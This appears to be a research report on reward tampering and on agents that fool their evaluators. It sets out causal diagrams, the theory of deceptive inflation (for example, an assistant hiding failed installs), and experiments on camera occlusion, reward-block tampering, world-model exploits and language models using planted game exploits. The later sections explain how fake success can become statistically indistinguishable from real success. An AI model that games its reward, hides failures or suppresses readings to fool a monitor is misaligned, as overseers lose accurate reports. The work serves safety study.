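In the grid of rocks and diamonds, Θ records which fakes the agent has picked up. The grid contains one real diamond, and the best honest route is to step up once, walk right, pushing the diamond ahead, and stop, leaving it in the goal area. Four fake diamonds fill the agent's field of view, so every goal square in sight seems to hold a diamond. If the agent tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear. A second special square adds fake rocks in the same way.

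Faking takes longer here but earns more at each step afterwards. Suppose the honest route, with the real diamond, takes 4 moves and then earns the agent 1 a step, while collecting the fakes and walking to the goal takes 12 moves and then earns it 2 a step. Over T steps, the agent earns T − 4 by the honest route and 2(T − 12) by faking, so faking earns more only in episodes longer than 20 steps.

The diagram for this problem contains two paths from the agent's first action to its next reward:

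$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

Along the first path, the agent moves the diamond, the reading shows it, and the reward rises. Along the second, the agent changes what the reading means. Because of this second path, Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function (Claim 6). A learned estimator adds a belief between the reading and the score but leaves the rest of the path unchanged.

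This analysis misses some kinds of steering. A robot that lays foil in a box changes the state, and the camera shows the foil correctly, so the action affects the estimate through the first path. Honest packing also uses that path, so designers who removed it to stop the foil would also remove the agent's reason to pack.

Claim 6 uses "may" because a path only shows that an effect is possible. If there is no path from the action through Θ to the reward, changing Θ cannot be an instrumental goal. If there is a path, whether changing Θ is a goal depends on the model's probabilities and rewards. For example, a robot might be able to knock the camera, but only in ways that blur the image and lower the robot's score. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that whenever a diagram with a single decision has a path from the decision through a variable to the reward, the agent has an incentive to change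 that variable in at least one model that fits the diagram. The proof builds such a model by setting every variable on the path equal to the one before it, so the reward equals the agent's choice of 0 or 1. In other models with the same arrows, the agent may have no such incentive.

A diagram can establish that an incentive is absent, and Farquhar and colleagues use one for this purpose. An ordinary agent in Camera Dropbox has an incentive to control all its later states and rewards. If training optimises each action only for its immediate reward, the diagram has no path from blocking the camera to the second box, so the agent no longer has an incentive to block the camera. It still has an incentive to influence whoever judges the present step. The remedies in Everitt and colleagues' Claims 7 to 9 likewise change what the reward depends on.

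An incentive also differs from an intention. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. A robot arm may block the camera because the camera hangs above the box. The diagram would contain a path through the camera's view, but the robot might have chosen the movement only because it was the shortest.

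### When the agent needs the same sensors

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent and the reward function use the same readings, so four fakes also hide from the agent what is really on those squares. Everitt and colleagues represent this with another path, from the reading to the agent's next action and on to later rewards. An agent that corrupts its own readings therefore loses information it could use, which weakens the incentive to tamper. The loss disappears if the agent has separate sensors. For example, a packing robot that steers by a camera on its wrist can cover the estimator's overhead camera and keep working normally.

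Even when the agent and the estimator share sensors, the protection lasts only while the agent needs the readings. A robot with a single camera can pack nine boxes and then hold the photograph over the lens instead of packing the tenth.

An agent can also corrupt only the information it doesn't need. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner receives its reward as one part of each observation, so it can set the delusion box to overwrite that part and leave the rest unchanged. Their goal-seeking agent is worse off, because its goal depends on the observations themselves and faking them hides the world from it. Their knowledge-seeking agent has the most to lose, because it seeks inputs that teach it about the world, and a program it wrote itself can teach it very little.

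Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal and good information much more valuable. In one special case, the environment can only replace the agent's program with one that always outputs zero. The delusion box supplies full reward as long as the original program survives, so the ideal reinforcement learner only has to protect its program, and it behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive. It still has reason to observe the world accurately, but none to do the task that the reward was meant to teach. A goal-seeking agent might also find somewhere safe first and then switch on the box.

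### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Write J for a policy's true performance and J_obs for the performance an evaluator credits it with. The evaluation error is the difference, Δ = J_obs − J. Let π* be a policy that performs best, and let π_obs score highest without performing best. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate a result from *When Your AIs Deceive You* as a plain comparison:

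$$\Delta(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \Delta(\pi^*) \;\geq\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})$$

The worse policy can score higher only if its advantage in evaluation error exceeds its loss in performance. For the well-trained packing robot, the photograph has a true success rate of 0 and a score of 0.95, an error of +0.95. Packing succeeds 95% of the time but scores 0.90, an error of about −0.05, because the camera sometimes misses a part. The photograph's advantage in error is about 1.00 and its loss in performance is 0.95, so it scores 0.05 higher than packing.

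*When Your AIs Deceive You* separates the two directions of error. For each course of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. Averaging each over everything a policy does gives Ē⁺ and Ē⁻, so that

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^{+} - \bar E^{-}.$$

Deceptive inflation means that both Ē⁺ and J_obs are higher, and overjustification means that both Ē⁻ and J are lower.

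The theorem is that π_obs must show at least one of these faults if π* does not also have the highest J_obs. In that case, going from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must rise. Either Ē⁺ rises, which is deceptive inflation, or Ē⁻ falls, which is overjustification, or both.

The theorem covers agents that learn from human comparisons. It assumes that the state fully determines what the person observes, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the person picks the better-looking of two attempts more reliably when the attempts' estimated values differ more. Under these assumptions, the agent learns to maximise J_obs. An agent scored by an estimator maximises J_obs by design, so the algebra applies to it even when the camera is noisy.

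The person in the theorem also doesn't know the agent's policy. If they reasoned perfectly and knew both the policy and how the world works, the gap between J_obs and J would vanish, as it did for the estimator that learned when the robot blocks the floor camera.

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The person sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 to the person, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can run the installation with error messages switched off, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r. If the log shows only the drivers, the person can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or tried CUDA and hid the failure. The person assigns probability p_H to the second explanation.

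Suppose r = 1, p_H = 0.5, and the installation works half the time. Trying openly is worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5, and the person judges it correctly. Trying with the errors switched off has a true value of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3. But the person values the ambiguous log at ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2, so they estimate this policy's value at ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5. Because this estimate is higher than the 3.5 for trying openly, the assistant learns to hide its failures. The person overestimates the policy's value by 1.5 on average, which is deceptive inflation.

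Hiding beats trying openly whenever the ambiguous log looks better than an open failure:

$$1 - p_H(5+r) > -4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

When r = 1, the threshold is 5/6. The threshold doesn't depend on how often the installation works, because the two policies differ only when it fails.

A more suspicious person would solve the problem in this case, but suspicion can also cause problems. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten. The assistant should then install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. But the person sees a log that mentions only the drivers and, if p_H is 0.9, values it at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. They can see that trying openly is worth −2.5, so they prefer it. The result is overjustification, in which the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. In the paper's experiments, agents trained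 with a simulated person made the predicted choices in both cases.

When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, the assistant won't stop after installing the drivers, however suspicious the person is. Trying with the errors switched off always looks better than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping would, and if the attempt succeeds, the person sees a working installation.

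### Why a helpful assistant may still interfere

The assistant that hides its errors does so because its score doesn't match what the person wants. Emmons and colleagues study an assistant that shares the person's reward, though at first only the person knows what they prefer. They find three reasons it may still give the person less information than it could.

The first reason is to pass on something the agent knows. In one example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the other software. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a person who picks at random from the full list succeeds one time in three. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the person always succeeds.

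Removing a version counts as interference because a shortened list, taken by itself, is less informative than a full one. But if the person knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell from the shorter list which ones are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies for the person and the assistant that avoids it. They also prove that the assistant never needs to take individual interfering actions if it has no private information, or if it can send the person unlimited messages without burdening either of them. Real messages don't meet this last condition, because they take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

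The second reason is to find out what the person wants. For example, a person is choosing between two computers on a cluster, both designed for ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for the person between a machine of this kind and one designed for graphics processors, and it doesn't know which the person prefers. To find out, it makes one of the two machines look like a graphics machine and watches which one the person picks.

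This is interference even at the level of the whole policy. The person could avoid it by using the choice between two similar machines as a code for their preference, but few people would think of that. Messages in both directions would remove the need for interference, but messages from the assistant alone would not, because the person has the missing information. The assistant could ask the person about a single decision, but asking about many would become tiresome.

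The third reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues model a person who chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's value and β measures how reliably the person chooses. The person must pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual page lists the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better.

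With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4. If β is 1, the person picks it 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1. The average is 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual. A person who never made mistakes would get 4 either way.

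Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a person chooses among five products. The person sees part of each product's value. The assistant sees the other part for some products, and all it can do is hide products. When it had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, until the loss of the person's own information outweighed the benefit. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, effectively making the choice itself.

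These results depend on the assistant sharing the person's goals, which designers can't take for granted in an agent trained on an estimator's score. Still, they show that interference alone doesn't prove gaming. Suppose engineers find a packing robot covering the scale under the box. The robot may be hiding empty boxes. But if the scale is bad at registering light parts and the estimator trusts it too much, covering the scale after packing a light part makes the estimator's belief more accurate. To find out which is happening, the engineers have to open the boxes and compare how many are full with the estimator's beliefs.

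## Have trained systems been seen to do this?

Yes, but the evidence is uneven. Trained agents have often exploited an estimator's mistakes while its sensors worked normally. Simple simulations provide the clearest cases of an agent changing what a camera could show, as well as the best-known demonstration of direct tampering.

### A gripper in front of the camera

In 2017 Paul Christiano and other researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using human judgements as feedback. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, a person looked at a screen and judged whether the hand was holding the object. The learning algorithm inferred a reward function from these judgements. The screen showed the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. It never learned the fine control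 that grasping takes.

In this case, the agent changed the estimate only by acting on its environment, without tampering with the camera, the person or the reward function's code. The image accurately showed the scene from that angle, but a hand covering the object on the screen was mistaken for a hand holding it. Moving in front of an object is much easier than grasping it, so the agent was likely to find the trick early through random movements.

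*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how agents move from amplifying superficial features to interfering with tests, logs and observation channels as they become more capable. The survey puts camera-angle hacks in the later stage, but the 2017 hand was very weak by today's standards. Whether an agent finds a trick may depend as much on how close the trick is to its ordinary behaviour as on how capable the agent is.

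In Camera Dropbox, a small grid built by Farquhar and colleagues, the agent goes further and pushes a box into the camera's line of sight. Here too the agent acts on the environment, but the camera follows a fixed rule and no learned estimator interprets the blocked view. The main experiments used a method that calculates the best action in every state, so the agent did not have to discover the trick by chance. Heath's figures for the neural network show that an agent can also find it by trial and error.

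A learned estimator might not reward the same behaviour. In a recorded run from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer, and most of the reward models gave less credit when the camera did not show the placement.

### Moving the blocks that store the reward

Most simulations deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) removes this channel and stores the reward in objects inside a simulated 3D world. In the main design, the reward is the distance between two blocks along one axis. A program writes a reward by placing the second block, and the agent reads the distance after the simulated physics has run.

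Suppose the first block is at 0 and the reward is 1, so the program puts the second block at 1. If the agent moves the second block to 5, it receives a reward of 5 until the program next writes a value. If it moves the first block to −4 instead, every later reward is 4 too high, because the program keeps placing the second block relative to the first block's original position.

The test task takes place in a large room with small apples worth 1 each. The agent can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door, behind which is a large apple worth 10 that ends the episode. Three agents learned this task from different kinds of feedback:

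- An ordinary reinforcement learning agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Moving the blocks changed its reward far more than apples did.
- An imitation learner read a demonstrator's recommended actions from the blocks. It left the blocks alone and collected apples, though somewhat less well than the demonstrator.
- A third agent received a neural network's rating of each action and maximised that rating one step at a time. It collected apples until one brought it next to a block, then picked the block up.

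The third agent shows why the location of a scoring mechanism matters. It had no incentive to cross the room to tamper, but it did tamper when the task brought it close enough. Kumar and colleagues expect accidental tampering to be hard to avoid when an agent has to handle the same objects for its task and its feedback.

The third agent tampers directly, even though it does so by moving blocks. The network rates the action correctly, and the agent then changes the stored rating. The ordinary agent could tamper in either way, because its feedback program reads one set of blocks to find the number of points collected and writes the reward to another. Moving the reward blocks is direct tampering, while moving the points blocks gives the program a false reading.

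REALab measures tampering as the difference between the value written and the value read. This measure cannot distinguish an agent that seeks out the blocks from one that bumps into them. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the agent's amount of corruption and true reward with a baseline agent's.

### Exploiting a learned simulator

Real robots are slow and easily damaged, so researchers also train policies inside *world models*, which predict what the robot's camera would show after each action. A reward model scores the predicted images. The policy can then earn a high score by finding actions whose results the world model predicts wrongly.

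David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early example in 2018. They trained an agent to avoid fireballs in a learned imitation of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from firing, but these movements did not work in the real game.

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it from a table. They trained a world model on 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot moving and handling things. A classifier scored each predicted frame by whether it looked like part of a demonstration of the task. In one predicted sequence, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box towards itself without touching it.

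The team ran these policies on the real robot and retrained the world model on recordings of what happened. They repeated this seven times and collected another 4.4 hours of data. A policy trained in the corrected model then lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts.

The quality of the world model mattered a great deal. Policies trained on experience generated by a smaller model failed all ten real attempts at each of three tasks. Amigo and colleagues call the smaller model "confidently wrong". On the humanoid task, the spread among its predictions was 0.275 times its error, compared with 0.665 for the larger model.

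Another of their policies exploited the reward without relying on an error in the predicted movements. A four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. It earned 1 for each frame that resembled the task and 10 for each frame with the cube in the goal. In short training episodes, one learning algorithm produced a policy that repeatedly approached the cube and backed away to collect the smaller reward.

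World models can overrate policies that never trained in them. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted outcomes with true ones across 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy. People judged from the predicted videos whether each attempt had succeeded. For the baseline world model, the line that best fits the results is

$$\text{judged success} = 0.919 \times \text{true success} + 0.087.$$

On this line, a policy with a true success rate of 10% appears to succeed about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% appears to succeed 91% of the time. The baseline model often showed failed grasps as successful. Its average error was 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for an improved model. The policies had not been optimised against either model, so these are errors a policy could exploit, but they aren't evidence that any policy did.

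A world model can become less optimistic without becoming better at evaluation. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on new failures reduced a model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points but also lowered the model's values for successful actions. A model with some errors may still rank policies well. Success rates predicted by *PlayWorld* (2026) correlated at 0.88 with those observed on real robots.

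Training in an imperfect world model can also produce real improvements. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a world model predicting a successful grasp when the real attempt fails. According to the paper, such errors grow because the model bases later predictions on its own earlier frames, and because the policy's behaviour moves away from the model's training data.

Starting some predicted sequences near critical moments and retraining the world model on the improved policy's behaviour limited the world model's errors. On a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method without these safeguards reached 50.9%, with no improvement on the longest tasks. The benchmark's own simulator determined success, so the world model's errors did not inflate these figures.

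*GroundedDream* (2026) reports a similar result on a real two-armed robot. Across four tasks, training in a world model corrected to better match reality raised success by 20 points over the initial policy. This was 12 points more than training in the uncorrected model, so the uncorrected model still raised success by 8 points.

### Robots trained against learned success detectors

The closest tests of this report's packing-robot example use a learned model to judge camera images of what the robot did. Luo and colleagues trained policies to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet, using different reward models. The initial policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it opened the upper drawer instead.

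Each training run used 5,040 attempts. Luo and colleagues then tested the policies in 512 scenes. They took the true outcome from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models were never given. As a control, they trained other policies on a reward computed from that record.

| Reward used in training | Change in success, points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, points |
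|---|---:|---:|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training against Robometer raised the true success rate, but it also widened the gap between judged and true success. Before training, Robometer gave an average success probability of 0.32, about 15 points above the true success rate. Afterwards the average was about 0.46, or 18 points above the true rate. Training on the simulator's record reduced the gap to about 7 points.

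On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average across all attempts was 0.32, because most achieved little and scored low. The policy could therefore raise its score by opening either drawer more often, even though Robometer scored the correct drawer slightly higher.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting behaviour. It multiplies the initial probability p₀ of each course of events τ by a factor that grows with its reward r:

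$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A smaller β allows a larger change. As a rough illustration, suppose every attempt scores the average for its kind, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures. With β = 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, while the share of the remaining, low-scoring failures falls.

The individual attempts show the same pattern. In five runs from a different initial policy, 302 attempts that had failed for reasons other than the wrong drawer became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

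In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack took the place of a right one. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one position. When the wrong cube was in that position, training increased wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%. Luo and colleagues had predicted both results before training.

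They also tested the drawer policies on a real robot arm, without further training. In 120 trials, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for policies trained against Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record. The two trained groups differed by 14.2 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25), so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

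This is steering without interference with the camera. The initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven, and training made that error more common.

Detectors can also signal success too early, as happened in the nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. In another task, where the robot had to pick up a can and place it elsewhere, the same vision-language model classified 26.1% of unfinished attempts as successful, sometimes while the robot was still picking up the can.

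In the same study, the researchers trained a real robot to put a lid on a pot. Before training one set of policies, they used demonstrations to rewrite the detector's instructions and reduce false reports of success. After about 100 episodes, these policies had a 20% higher success rate than those trained with the original instructions. They also did about as well as policies trained on the true outcome, which suggests that false reports, rather than the difficulty of moving the lid, limited the other policies' success.

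### Planted exploits in text games

In the robot studies, researchers can identify exploitation because they have a separate record of what happened. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead adds known exploits to text games and automatically records when a language model uses one.

Each game comes with a simulated file system that the model can search, read and change. In single-player games, it may contain a hidden solution or source code with a deliberate bug. In two-player games, it may contain the opponent's instructions or a file whose contents appear in the opponent's messages each turn. For each exploit, a function h(obs, a) returns 1 if action a, taken after observation obs, triggers the exploit and 0 otherwise, so no person or other language model has to interpret what happened.

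Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games. In each test, a model played the same game three times and remembered the earlier rounds. The test counted as hacked if the model triggered an exploit in any round. Averaged over models and types of exploit, the hack rate was 17.2%.

| Planted exploit | Average hack rate |
|---|---:|
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
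| Reading a hidden solution | 12.7% |
| Changing what the opponent sees | 3.8% |

Model averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's behaviour with one exploit did not reliably predict its behaviour with another. For example, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of tests.

In further experiments on five of the models, most hacked more often as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked less when told this. In a series of ten Wordle games, models often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

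These exploits do not fool the scorer or change the reward function. Using the bug or changing the opponent's messages affects the game, while reading a file gives the model information. A model that reads the answer to Wordle and enters it has broken the intended rules, but the word is right and the game correctly records a win.

Hack-Verifiable Environments therefore shows that language models will often take an unintended route to a high score when one is available, but it does not measure how often they would steer an estimator. The automatic check also records only a model's actions, so a model that opened the solution file while searching every folder would count as hacking even if it ignored the answer.

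### What the experiments have not shown

None of these experiments shows a robot learning to cover a camera or make its view misleading to raise a learned estimator's score, while also measuring true success separately. The gripper learned a camera trick in simulation, but people judged it. Camera Dropbox measures both the trick and the true outcome, but its camera follows a fixed rule. The drawer experiments have a learned detector and a reliable record of success, but the policies don't interfere with the camera.

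Researchers could test this directly by adding a loose panel near the camera in the drawer task. They could then compare how often a policy trained against Robometer and a policy trained on the simulator's record each moved the panel in front of the lens. These studies also don't show whether a trained robot would raise its score by gradually shifting sensor readings or by influencing the data used to retrain its estimator.

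Experiments that edit a model's parameters cannot fill this gap. Lambert and colleagues made a controller fail by adjusting the parameters of its learned dynamics model, which let them choose the error. An agent that can affect only the sensor readings may be unable to produce the same error.

In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues distinguish how directly a study supports a claim from the level of outcome it measures, such as a model's predictions or a robot's behaviour. Lambert and colleagues measured a large effect on behaviour, but their result is only indirect evidence about what an agent could do through observations. The humanoid experiment gives more direct evidence, because the policies found the world model's errors by choosing actions. But that world model received no new camera images during an attempt, and a real image would have shown that the box was still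 on the table.

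## When can sensor readings not tell fake success from real success?

A real camera image would have exposed the error in the humanoid's world model, but some fakes produce the same readings as real success. An estimator that has only those readings cannot tell the two apart, however well its designers trained it.

### Comparing whole histories

Two courses of events are *indistinguishable* if they give the same probability to every possible sequence of sensor readings. Suppose the robot packs the part in one of them and puts up a photograph in the other. They are indistinguishable if, for every sequence of every length n,

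$$\Pr(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid \text{real}) = \Pr(o_1,\dots,o_n \mid \text{fake}).$$

The definition compares probabilities because sensors are noisy, so even a full box does not always produce the same sequence of readings. It covers whole sequences because readings can look normal one at a time but abnormal together. The camera in the packing example reports "part in box" in 95% of its readings of a full box and misses the part at random in the rest. Suppose the photograph hangs from a loose clip. On 95% of days it stays up and every reading is positive, and on the other days it has fallen and every reading is negative. Any single reading is positive with probability 0.95, just as for a full box. But ten readings taken on the same day include both positives and negatives about 40% of the time for a full box and never for the photograph.

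Estimators usually also receive a record of the agent's actions. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer et al., 2022) studies an adversary that alters what a trained agent observes. It calls the alteration perfect if the agent's whole history of observations and actions has the same distribution as it would without the adversary. This is stricter than matching the camera's reports alone. If the recorded commands send the robot's arm to the shelf where the photographs are, and the estimator has learned what is on that shelf, it can detect the fake from the commands even though it can't from the images. From here on, "readings" includes recorded actions.

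Readings can match in this sense even when most of them are false. In an example from Franzmeyer and colleagues, the world starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the agent sees one report of the state. An adversary that always reports the wrong state reverses these frequencies, which anyone would notice after watching enough episodes. If it instead always misreports A but misreports B only half the time, the frequencies stay at 1/3 and 2/3. Two-thirds of the reports are then false, and no statistic computed from the reports can reveal this.

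### The lowest error that any test can reach

Most fakes match real success only approximately. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *total variation distance*. Let P be the probabilities of the reading sequences under real success and Q their probabilities under the fake. The distance is the largest gap between the two for any set A of sequences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A\,[\,Q(A) - P(A)\,]$$

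It is 0 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if no sequence can occur under both.

Any test answers "fake" for some set A of sequences and "real" for the rest. It wrongly rejects a real success with probability P(A) and wrongly accepts a fake with probability 1 − Q(A). If real and fake successes are equally common, its error rate is the average of the two:

$$\tfrac12\,[\,P(A) + 1 - Q(A)\,] = \tfrac12\,\big[\,1 - (Q(A) - P(A))\,\big] \;\geq\; \frac{1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

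The best test uses the set A with the largest gap, so it reaches this bound. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives the same result for the sum of the two errors, which is at least 1 − TV. When the distance is zero, no test does better than a coin flip. The bound also applies to learned estimators, because an estimator with a cut-off, such as "accept if the belief is above 0.9", is a test.

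Statisticians often use the inequality in the other direction. To keep both kinds of error at or below 5%, a test needs a distance of at least 0.9. As *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) explains, a standard way to show that no method can estimate something accurately is to find two possible truths that are far apart but give nearly the same observations. A full box and an empty box, each behind a good photograph, are such a pair.

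Suppose the photograph produces a positive report every time. A full box sometimes produces a negative one, so the best test answers "fake" whenever all the reports are positive. A full box produces n positive reports in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the distance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ and the lowest error rate is 0.95ⁿ/2, which is 47.5% after one report, 30% after ten and 5% after 45.

A photograph that produces positive reports 96% of the time is much harder to catch. After 100 independent reports, every test still has an error rate of at least 38%, and reducing it to 5% takes roughly 4,600 reports. Vallinayagam and colleagues recall the rule behind such figures. Up to a constant factor, the number of readings needed is 1/H², where H² compares the probabilities p and q of a single reading x:

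$$H^2 = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2$$

H² is about 0.05 for the photograph that never fails and about 0.0006 for the 96% photograph. If the photograph's rate were 95.5%, the test would need about 20,000 reports. If the rate were exactly 95% and the errors were independent, no number of reports would be enough.

An agent can also make the readings from two situations match by suppressing some of them. Suppose a poor scale reads "heavy" 60% of the time when a box is full and 40% of the time when it is empty. An empty box would then give about 40 "heavy" and 60 "light" readings out of 100. If the agent suppresses 33 of the "light" readings, 40 of the remaining 67 are "heavy", or about 60%, as for a full box. Vallinayagam and colleagues call this subtractive contamination and describe it as selective censoring. An estimator that counted the missing readings could detect it,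 unless readings from full boxes go missing just as often.

A test can look better than it is when one hypothesis is more common than the other. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) points out that always choosing the more common hypothesis, without looking at any data, gives an error rate equal to the frequency of the other. If the robot uses a photograph in one run out of twenty, an estimator that accepts every apparent success has an error rate of 5% but detects none of the photographs.

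### When the readings are too clean

An estimator that knows about photographs can allow for them. Suppose that before any reports arrive, it gives probability 0.45 to the part being in the box, 0.45 to an empty box in plain view, and 0.10 to an empty box behind a photograph. Let f be the probability that the photograph produces a positive report. After n positive reports in a row, the belief that the part is in the box is

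$$b_n = \frac{0.45 \times 0.95^n}{0.45 \times 0.95^n + 0.45 \times 0.05^n + 0.10 \times f^n}.$$

| Positive reports in a row | Belief if the photograph always reads positive | Belief if it reads positive 95% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.82 |

If the photograph always reads positive, the estimator's belief that a real part is present rises and then falls. Two positive reports almost rule out an uncovered empty box, leaving either a real part or a photograph. Each further positive report slightly lowers the probability of a real part, because a real part is less certain than the photograph to produce one. By the thirtieth report, the photograph is more likely than a real part.

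Ten positive reports leave the belief at 0.73, but nine positive reports and one negative one raise it almost to 1. This is because this photograph cannot produce a negative report, and an empty box in plain view would almost never produce nine positive reports out of ten.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in other settings. In one hypothetical example, a laboratory test with a 30% error rate checks whether the clay of a Roman pot is British. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop whose process makes the test positive 90% of the time wherever the clay is from, and half of that workshop's pots are British. As positive results accumulate, the probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five tests and then falls towards 50%.

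Gunn and colleagues find a similar pattern for witnesses who identify a suspect in a police line-up. If one line-up in 10,000 is so biased that nearly every witness picks the suspect, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. They attribute both results to a hidden failure state that is unlikely at first but becomes a better explanation as the agreement grows. The photograph is also such a failure state, but the agent can cause it on purpose.

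The effect disappears if the photograph reproduces the camera's normal error rate, with errors as independent as those for a real part. Every report, positive or negative, is then equally likely from the part and from the photograph, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{part}\mid \text{reports})}{\Pr(\text{photo}\mid \text{reports})} = \frac{0.45}{0.10} \times 1 = 4.5$$

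Once the reports have ruled out an empty box in plain view, the belief settles at 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and further reports don't change it. The remaining doubt depends entirely on the prior. If the estimator had started with a probability of 0.01 for the photograph and divided the rest equally, the same evidence would have brought the belief to 0.98.

The prior therefore has to be right, and engineers cannot check it from these reports. They could set it by opening a sample of boxes, but the robot's behaviour may change afterwards. Suppose the robot later puts up the matching photograph in nine runs out of ten and packs the part in the tenth. The estimator still ends each run with a belief of about 0.82 that the box is full, although only one box in ten is. Runs with mostly negative reports have disappeared, but they would also disappear if the robot had become good at packing.

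### Attacks that look like normal operation

Engineers who protect power grids and water networks ask a similar question about attackers. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, answer it for linear systems, in which the effects of separate causes simply add up. Let y(x, u, t) be the sensor output at time t if the system starts in state x and the attacker applies the input u, which may change the physical state, the sensor readings or both. An attack is undetectable exactly when, for some starting states x₁ and x₂,

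$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad\text{at every time } t.$$

In a system without noise, an attack is indistinguishable from normal operation if an unattacked system could have given the same output from some starting state, possibly a different one. Any alarm that sounded for the attack would also have to sound for that normal system.

Whether an attack meets the condition depends on what the monitor compares. A *static* monitor compares readings taken at the same moment, while a *dynamic* monitor also uses the equations for how the state changes. Suppose a water tank has a level sensor and a flow meter on its only known pipe. With the pipe shut, an agent secretly drains the tank by 1 cm a step, so the level readings go 50, 49, 48 cm. Each level is possible with no flow, so a static monitor finds nothing wrong. A dynamic monitor detects the leak because the level should not change while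 the pipe is shut.

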